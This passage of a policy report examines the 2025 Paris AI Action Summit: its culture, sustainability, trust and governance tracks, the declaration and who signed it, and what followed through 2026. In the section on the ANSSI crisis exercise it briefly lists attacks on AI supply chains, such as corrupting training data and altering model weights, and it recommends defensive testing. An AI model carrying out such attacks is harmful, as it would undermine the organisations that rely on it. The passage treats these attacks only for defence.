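The track covered both innovation and culture, so it included two groups with conflicting interests. AI developers want large amounts of text, music and images to train their models, while many writers, musicians and publishers want control over that use and a share of the money. Varza acknowledged in the press kit that intellectual property was especially sensitive in culture, and that AI needed a suitable framework from the start.

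The Culture Ministry took the lead in public. Rachida Dati, then culture minister, opened a cultural weekend at the French national library on 8 February and said she had wanted to organise it with Macron. According to the ministry's text of her speech, it was the first time an international meeting on AI had given culture its own theme.

The library presented ways of managing museum collections and research that uses AI to help people trace their ancestors. The Conciergerie, a medieval palace nearby, hosted "Machina Sapiens", an exhibition of art made with AI. Dati also announced a programme of residencies in the United States for eight artists working with AI. Fidji Simo, one of the executives who had signed the open letter supporting Current AI, backed the programme.

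#### What the minister wanted

Dati wanted French culture included in AI systems and its creators paid. These aims do not conflict for works whose copyright has expired. The national library and the national audiovisual archive had already joined ARGIMI, a consortium to develop French AI. Dati argued that models trained without collections like theirs would leave out much of the country's heritage. She called for guidelines on payment for works still under copyright.

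She also wanted clear labels to distinguish human work from machine-made work, and pointed to the music service Deezer, which had built a tool to detect AI-generated songs. She asked how publishers and journalists could earn a fair return when AI systems use their reporting to produce competing text. The organisers had included the same concern in Varza's track, calling for business models that would support reliable information.

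Dati promised a round table at the Grand Palais the following Monday, where heads of state, technology companies and artists would try to agree on a framework that respected creators' rights. The summit produced no binding agreement on payment. The declaration lists intellectual property among the subjects that call for global reflection, but it does not oblige developers to pay creators or disclose their training data.

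#### What was left open

Most of the hard questions were left to processes that were only starting. Dati and Clara Chappaz, the junior minister for AI, launched a national consultation on an "ethical market" in which developers would obtain cultural works lawfully. A French advisory council on copyright had already reported on the transparency of AI models and was preparing a second report, on payment, for the end of that summer.

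Transparency comes first because a novelist cannot ask for payment without knowing that a developer used her book. Even with full disclosure, negotiators would have to decide whether each author should give permission or an organisation could license works for many authors, and how to value one book among millions. Dati did not answer these questions in February 2025. She intended the French consultation to inform the European Union's work on applying its AI Act, which suggests that she did not expect France to settle the questions alone.

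### The coalition for sustainable AI

Innovation and culture is the only track whose section in the press kit covers sustainability, so the subject was nominally Varza's. But the Ministry for the Ecological Transition ran the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, and the Foreign Ministry's memo lists Ecolab, the ecology ministry's innovation unit, as the leader of a sustainable AI strand. In practice, sustainable AI was close to a sixth track. Varza's consultations may have contributed ideas, but the coalition's launch document does not mention her.

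Agnès Pannier-Runacher, then ecology minister, announced the coalition on 11 February 2025. France had founded it with the United Nations Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. Membership grew quickly during the first three months:

| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All partners | 91 | Nearly 140 |
| Countries | 10 | 14 |
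| Companies | 39, plus 8 start-ups and small firms | 37 large companies |

The February figures come from the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *Lancement d'une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025), and the May figures come from the Foreign Ministry. The number of companies may appear to have fallen only because the two counts define a large company differently. The May figures are too old to show the coalition's size in December 2026.

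The ten founding countries included the United Kingdom, which did not sign the declaration. The United States, China and India were not among them. The founding companies included the chipmaker Nvidia, IBM, Baidu and Mistral, but not Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or OpenAI, whose data centres and models account for a large part of the industry's demand for electricity.

Members joined to share knowledge and publicise solutions. Several related projects accompanied the launch. Experts from the main international standards bodies had met four times since October 2024 and published a plan for measuring AI's environmental impact consistently. The International Energy Agency announced an observatory on energy and AI. Teams in the Frugal AI Challenge built models to detect climate disinformation, areas at risk of wildfire, and the sound of chainsaws or vehicles that might reveal illegal logging.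 The judges scored each model on its energy use as well as its accuracy.

In the press kit, the organisers called AI's energy use "untenable" and had wanted participants to commit to low-carbon energy and greener investment. The coalition's launch document contains no such commitments from its members and no limits on their consumption. Agreed measurements would still be useful, because customers and regulators cannot compare companies' environmental claims when each company calculates its impact differently.

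## Trust in AI and global governance: Guillaume Poupard, Henri Verdier and the declaration

Guillaume Poupard's track on trust in AI covered safety and security, the main subjects of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The best-documented event in its field was a cyber crisis exercise organised by the French cybersecurity agency. Henri Verdier's track on global governance mapped the subjects that international cooperation on AI should cover. An adviser in Bouverot's team negotiated the summit's declaration. Fifty-eight countries signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

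### Guillaume Poupard

Poupard trained as a weapons engineer and has a doctorate in cryptology. He ran ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, from 2014 to 2022, and later became deputy chief executive of Docaposte, the digital subsidiary of the French post office, according to the telecommunications company Orange. Orange (2025) announced on 11 December that he would become its chief trust officer on 1 February 2026. He leads its digital sovereignty strategy and helps develop its cybersecurity, cloud and AI services.

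Poupard also co-chairs France's AI and digital council (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique) with Bouverot, according to the council. In April 2026 the council published *IA & cybersécurité* (2026), a short note about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The council had seen reactions to Mythos that ranged from panic to denial. Poupard's two posts overlap because the council, a public body, writes about AI and cybersecurity, and his employer sells services in both.

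### What the trust track planned

The summit had three headings: science, solutions and standards. The organisers thought the work on science had begun at Bletchley, with efforts towards a scientific consensus about AI. Poupard's contact group was to add open technical tools that anyone could use, and common standards to keep countries' requirements from diverging. The tools and standards depend on each other. Free tools let a small company test a model for weaknesses, but its customers can compare the results with those of other companies only if everyone tests in the same way.

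The AI Action Summit promised in its press kit to deliver results on AI's effects on cybersecurity, on serious malicious use and on the manipulation of information. It also promised to review the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made.

Australia's industry department, DISR, which took part in the track, described a more modest focus on improving what governments had set up through the earlier summits: the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the international scientific report on AI safety and the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Indian magazine Down To Earth also summarised the track's mission as consolidating ways to build trust.

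Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit, so it was not a product of Poupard's track. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio coordinated the report, which had more than a hundred contributors, and published it a week before the Paris summit. The network of safety institutes was also older than the summit, although its members held their second meeting in Paris that week.

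### The cyber crisis exercise

On 11 February 2025, while heads of state met at the Grand Palais, ANSSI ran a crisis exercise at Campus Cyber, a centre for the cybersecurity industry. More than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, according to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025). The summit's organisers had expected 250 to 300. ANSSI wanted to bring together AI and cybersecurity specialists, who it thought did not cooperate enough.

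The participants worked through two scenarios in which attackers had compromised an AI supply chain, meaning the data, models and software that an organisation takes from outside suppliers. They started from the principle that an AI system is first of all an information system, so the usual security precautions still apply. They then identified problems that those precautions do not fully cover:

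- An organisation may not know where its models and data came from. Open-source models are easier to inspect, but their users have to follow security alerts and install corrections quickly.
- Attackers can corrupt training data, or steal or alter a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
- Some models are so opaque that investigators cannot tell what went wrong unless the developers designed the system to keep suitable records.
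- Suppliers and customers may disagree about who is responsible when a model behaves abnormally.

Their recommendations included attacking a model before putting it into service, for instance with malicious prompts, and testing security on a limited version first. They also recommended keeping training computers strictly apart from those that serve customers. ANSSI said that these recommendations committed neither the participants nor the organisers.

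In September 2025, ANSSI released its report on the exercise, along with a free kit in English so that other organisations could run it themselves. This is close to the "open, universally accessible" solutions that the trust track had planned. The exercise drew on an analysis of cyber risks to AI that ANSSI had produced with other French public bodies and that 19 countries co-signed.

ANSSI says it organised the exercise with Campus Cyber and several of its members. Some connection to Poupard's track is likely, because the track had promised results on AI and cybersecurity and he knew the agency well, but he had left ANSSI more than two years earlier.

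### Information manipulation and company commitments

The other planned results are harder to trace. The organisers had promised several pieces of work on information manipulation that would measure AI's real effect and show how AI could also help counter it. The French Foreign Ministry included none of them among the examples in its May 2025 memo. In the declaration, governments promised only to keep addressing the risks.

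Chappaz told the Assemblée nationale in March 2025 that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, would contribute its expertise to closer European cooperation on the subject. She presented this as a decision European ministers had taken in Warsaw, not as a result of the summit.

The review of company commitments should have been simpler, because the companies had made specific promises at Seoul. CSIS found that many had kept those promises, but none presented its safety framework at the summit. Instead, they talked about innovation and showed new products. A public comparison of the frameworks would have taken little effort and shown which companies had done less.

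### INESIA and ROOST

Two other initiatives from the same weeks resemble what the trust track wanted, but other people launched them. Chappaz announced INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025. A defence and security office under the prime minister leads it with the Directorate General for Enterprise, according to InDiplomacy.

INESIA is a partnership of four existing public bodies. According to LNE (2025), they are ANSSI, Inria, the digital analysis office PEReN and LNE itself, a national testing laboratory that had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. In Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the government presented the institute as one of its own measures and as a first in Europe. The United Kingdom already had an AI safety institute, so INESIA could be a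 first only within the European Union.

Google, OpenAI, the games platform Roblox and the messaging service Discord launched ROOST, a project to provide open-source tools for online safety, at the summit with more than $27 million (Jackson, 2025, *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*). ROOST is a good example of the approach of Poupard's track, which had called for free safety tools, but it came from the private sector and not from the track.

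### Henri Verdier

Verdier was France's ambassador for digital affairs from 2018 to 2025, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Henri Verdier*, and already held that post when he became a thematic envoy. Before that, he founded companies, launched the government's open data site, data.gouv.fr, and directed the state's digital department. He now runs the Inria Foundation. Chappaz left the government in October 2025 and replaced him as ambassador by a decree of 10 December, with AI added to the title, according to ActuIA's *Clara Chappaz*.

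In March 2026, Verdier told a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence that replacing an American monopoly with a French one would improve neither democracy nor the market (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 2*, 2026). He preferred India's approach to digital payments. India obliges every bank to provide free technical interfaces, and more than 600 private services compete on top of them. Google has the largest share but cannot shut out its rivals, because it does not own the infrastructure.

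### The map of AI governance

The governance track started from the problem that countries took part unequally in international AI initiatives. According to the summit's press kit, only seven countries, including France, took part in all the major ones, and 119 took part in none. Separate initiatives had also multiplied, such as the G7's Hiroshima process and an agreement on deceptive election content that companies had signed without governments. The organisers thought that having so many initiatives disadvantaged small companies, which find it harder to deal with several sets of rules. They wanted better coordination between the existing bodies rather than a single new body to replace them.

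The figures show that many governments were absent, but they don't measure influence, since a country can join every initiative without changing any of them.

Verdier co-chaired the contact group with Abhishek Singh, a senior official at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* counts 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, which met for seven months. That makes 52 members, fewer than the 70 "partners" in the press kit, which may include organisations that the group only consulted.

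The group listed the subjects that governance should cover, to find gaps and overlaps. The list included established principles such as transparency, safety and accountability, and newer concerns such as linguistic diversity and market structure. The group treated public infrastructure, open standards and skills as no less important than formal texts, which fits Verdier's interest in Indian payments. Its members also agreed that codes of conduct and shared practices, not just regulation, count as governance.

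The group made less progress on making different countries' standards and policies compatible, and Singh and Verdier described those discussions as inconclusive. They thought the range of issues called for a designed system of governance, but acknowledged that the group had not properly debated this.

The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives, based on declarations by the organisations running them. The co-chairs decided not to publish it because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check those declarations. They kept it available to group members, the organisations concerned and the officials carrying out the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Their caution was understandable, but it made the track less useful, because few of the governments outside the initiatives, which most needed a guide to them, would have seen the review.

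### The GPAI meeting

France also tried to widen participation through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). At a ministerial meeting in Belgrade in December 2024, GPAI reaffirmed a plan to bring its members and those of the OECD together on an equal footing (GPAI, 2024). Ministers were due to agree on a new action plan in Paris on 9 February 2025, with the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, taking part. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers* reports that Ivan, then Romania's economy minister, addressed the Paris meeting.

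GPAI had 44 members at the time. Seven more countries said they were interested in joining: Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda. Croatia, Malta and Romania were EU members and so already subject to the European AI Act. Even if all seven had come from the 119 countries outside every initiative, 112 would still have been outside. GPAI was still meeting a year after the Paris summit. Its council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs, according to GPAI (2026).

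### The declaration

The declaration is short and not legally binding. Its signatories set six priorities:

1. Make AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides.
2. Ensure that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy.
3. Encourage innovation while avoiding market concentration.
4. Use AI in ways that benefit work and labour markets.
5. Make AI sustainable for people and the planet.
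6. Strengthen international cooperation on governance.

The actions listed under these priorities concern energy, the network of observatories on work, and the public interest platform that became Current AI. The declaration lists no equivalent action for trust in AI. A separate three-sentence paragraph covers safety. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to continue work on information integrity and transparency.

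In diplomatic language, "noting" the commitments is just short of ignoring them and far from endorsing them, according to an analysis on eTrade for all, a UN-led site on digital trade. The paragraph contains no new test, deadline or limit for the developers of powerful models.

#### Who negotiated it

Constance Mickiewicz, an adviser on the summit team, negotiated the text of the declaration, according to the OECD's profile of her, *Constance Mickiewicz*. She had worked on G7 and G20 summits and later became special adviser to Bouverot. Nothing in the profile suggests that she wrote the declaration alone, and Verdier's group may have supplied ideas for the passages on governance. But according to his and Singh's account of their work, the group's members did not negotiate the text as a group.

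Most of the bargaining was over before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union circulated a text to member states on 7 February, three days before the summit. The only change was to the title, and the Council called it minor.

#### How many signed

The best count of the declaration's signatories is 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Canadian Prime Minister's website lists exactly these 60, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reports that the Élysée also gave a figure of 58 countries.

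The higher totals mostly include organisations. The Wire wrote of 61 countries, but CSIS used the same figure for countries and regional blocs combined. The French Foreign Ministry later counted 64 countries and international organisations. Digital Watch's longer list has 73 numbered entries because it adds bodies such as UNESCO, Sciences Po and Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which leaves 57 different states. These 57 and the list's seven intergovernmental bodies add up to 64, which may be how the ministry reached its figure.

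#### Why two governments refused

According to CSIS, a British government spokesperson told the Financial Times that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on harder questions of national security. The declaration covers only civil uses of AI, so it could not address military questions, but earlier summits had accepted the same limit.

Within days of the refusal, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, so the refusal can't be explained only as a defence of the Bletchley agenda, as some observers took it. Laetitia Saint-Paul, the French member of parliament who chaired the March 2025 hearing with Chappaz, suggested that Britain wanted to keep room for its own progress in AI. Chappaz said France still hoped to win the British over.

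The American government reportedly objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusion, diversity and the environment. The law firm Pinsent Masons considered the precise reasons unclear, but noted that parts of the text conflicted with the new Trump administration's direction.

Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit supports this reading. He warned that hasty legislation could kill AI and criticised European rules on online content and data protection. He suggested that large companies might ask for safety regulation to protect their own position. A stronger text on governance might have satisfied London, but it would probably have made the United States even less likely to sign.

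### The dispute over safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, asked countries not to sign the declaration, which it found vague and unambitious. CSIS thought AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That is an exaggeration, since the declaration has a paragraph on safety and the press kit has a section on trust. But neither document contains any new requests to AI companies.

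The organisers maintained that they had broadened the subject without dropping it. In the press kit, they described safety and security as central to trust, and trust as a condition for AI in the public interest. The Foreign Ministry's memo called for an ambitious response to the most extreme risks and to harms that were already visible. Its examples included a February 2024 fraud in which criminals used a deepfake, a convincing AI-made imitation, to take $26 million from a company in Hong Kong.

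The analysis on eTrade for all takes nearly the opposite view, praising the summit for moving away from "speculative" long-term risks towards jobs, innovation and the public good. If that description is accurate, the critics were right about what happened, and the analysis differs from them only in welcoming it.

The organisers were right that fraud and cyberattacks are safety problems, and ANSSI's exercise was useful work on them. But the critics were mainly worried about the most capable models, and the summit did little about those. The two concerns turned out to be closely connected. Fourteen months after Paris, the abilities of one advanced model, Mythos, had become an urgent cybersecurity problem, and Poupard and Bouverot's council was writing about it.

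### After Paris

The declaration's clearest commitment on governance was to support two new UN bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts are to assess research on AI. The dialogue was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and is open to every member state. Both bodies therefore address the absence of 119 countries more directly than a larger GPAI could. The Paris summit deserves limited credit for them, since governments had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create them.

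Bouverot co-chaired a different meeting with a similar name, the AI Governance Dialogue that the International Telecommunication Union held in Geneva on 10 July 2025. According to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), it took place during a wider summit with participants from around 170 countries.

Some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they might ask for the series of AI summits to end because the Paris summit had achieved so little. India nevertheless hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Bouverot said there that the focus had moved from action to impact, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026). On safety, she concentrated on children and called for stronger age checks and action against cyberbullying.

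France returned to the safety of AI systems themselves on 9 November 2026, with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In July 2024, Bouverot had not wanted companies to make further voluntary commitments on testing, but the Paris Call consisted largely of such commitments.
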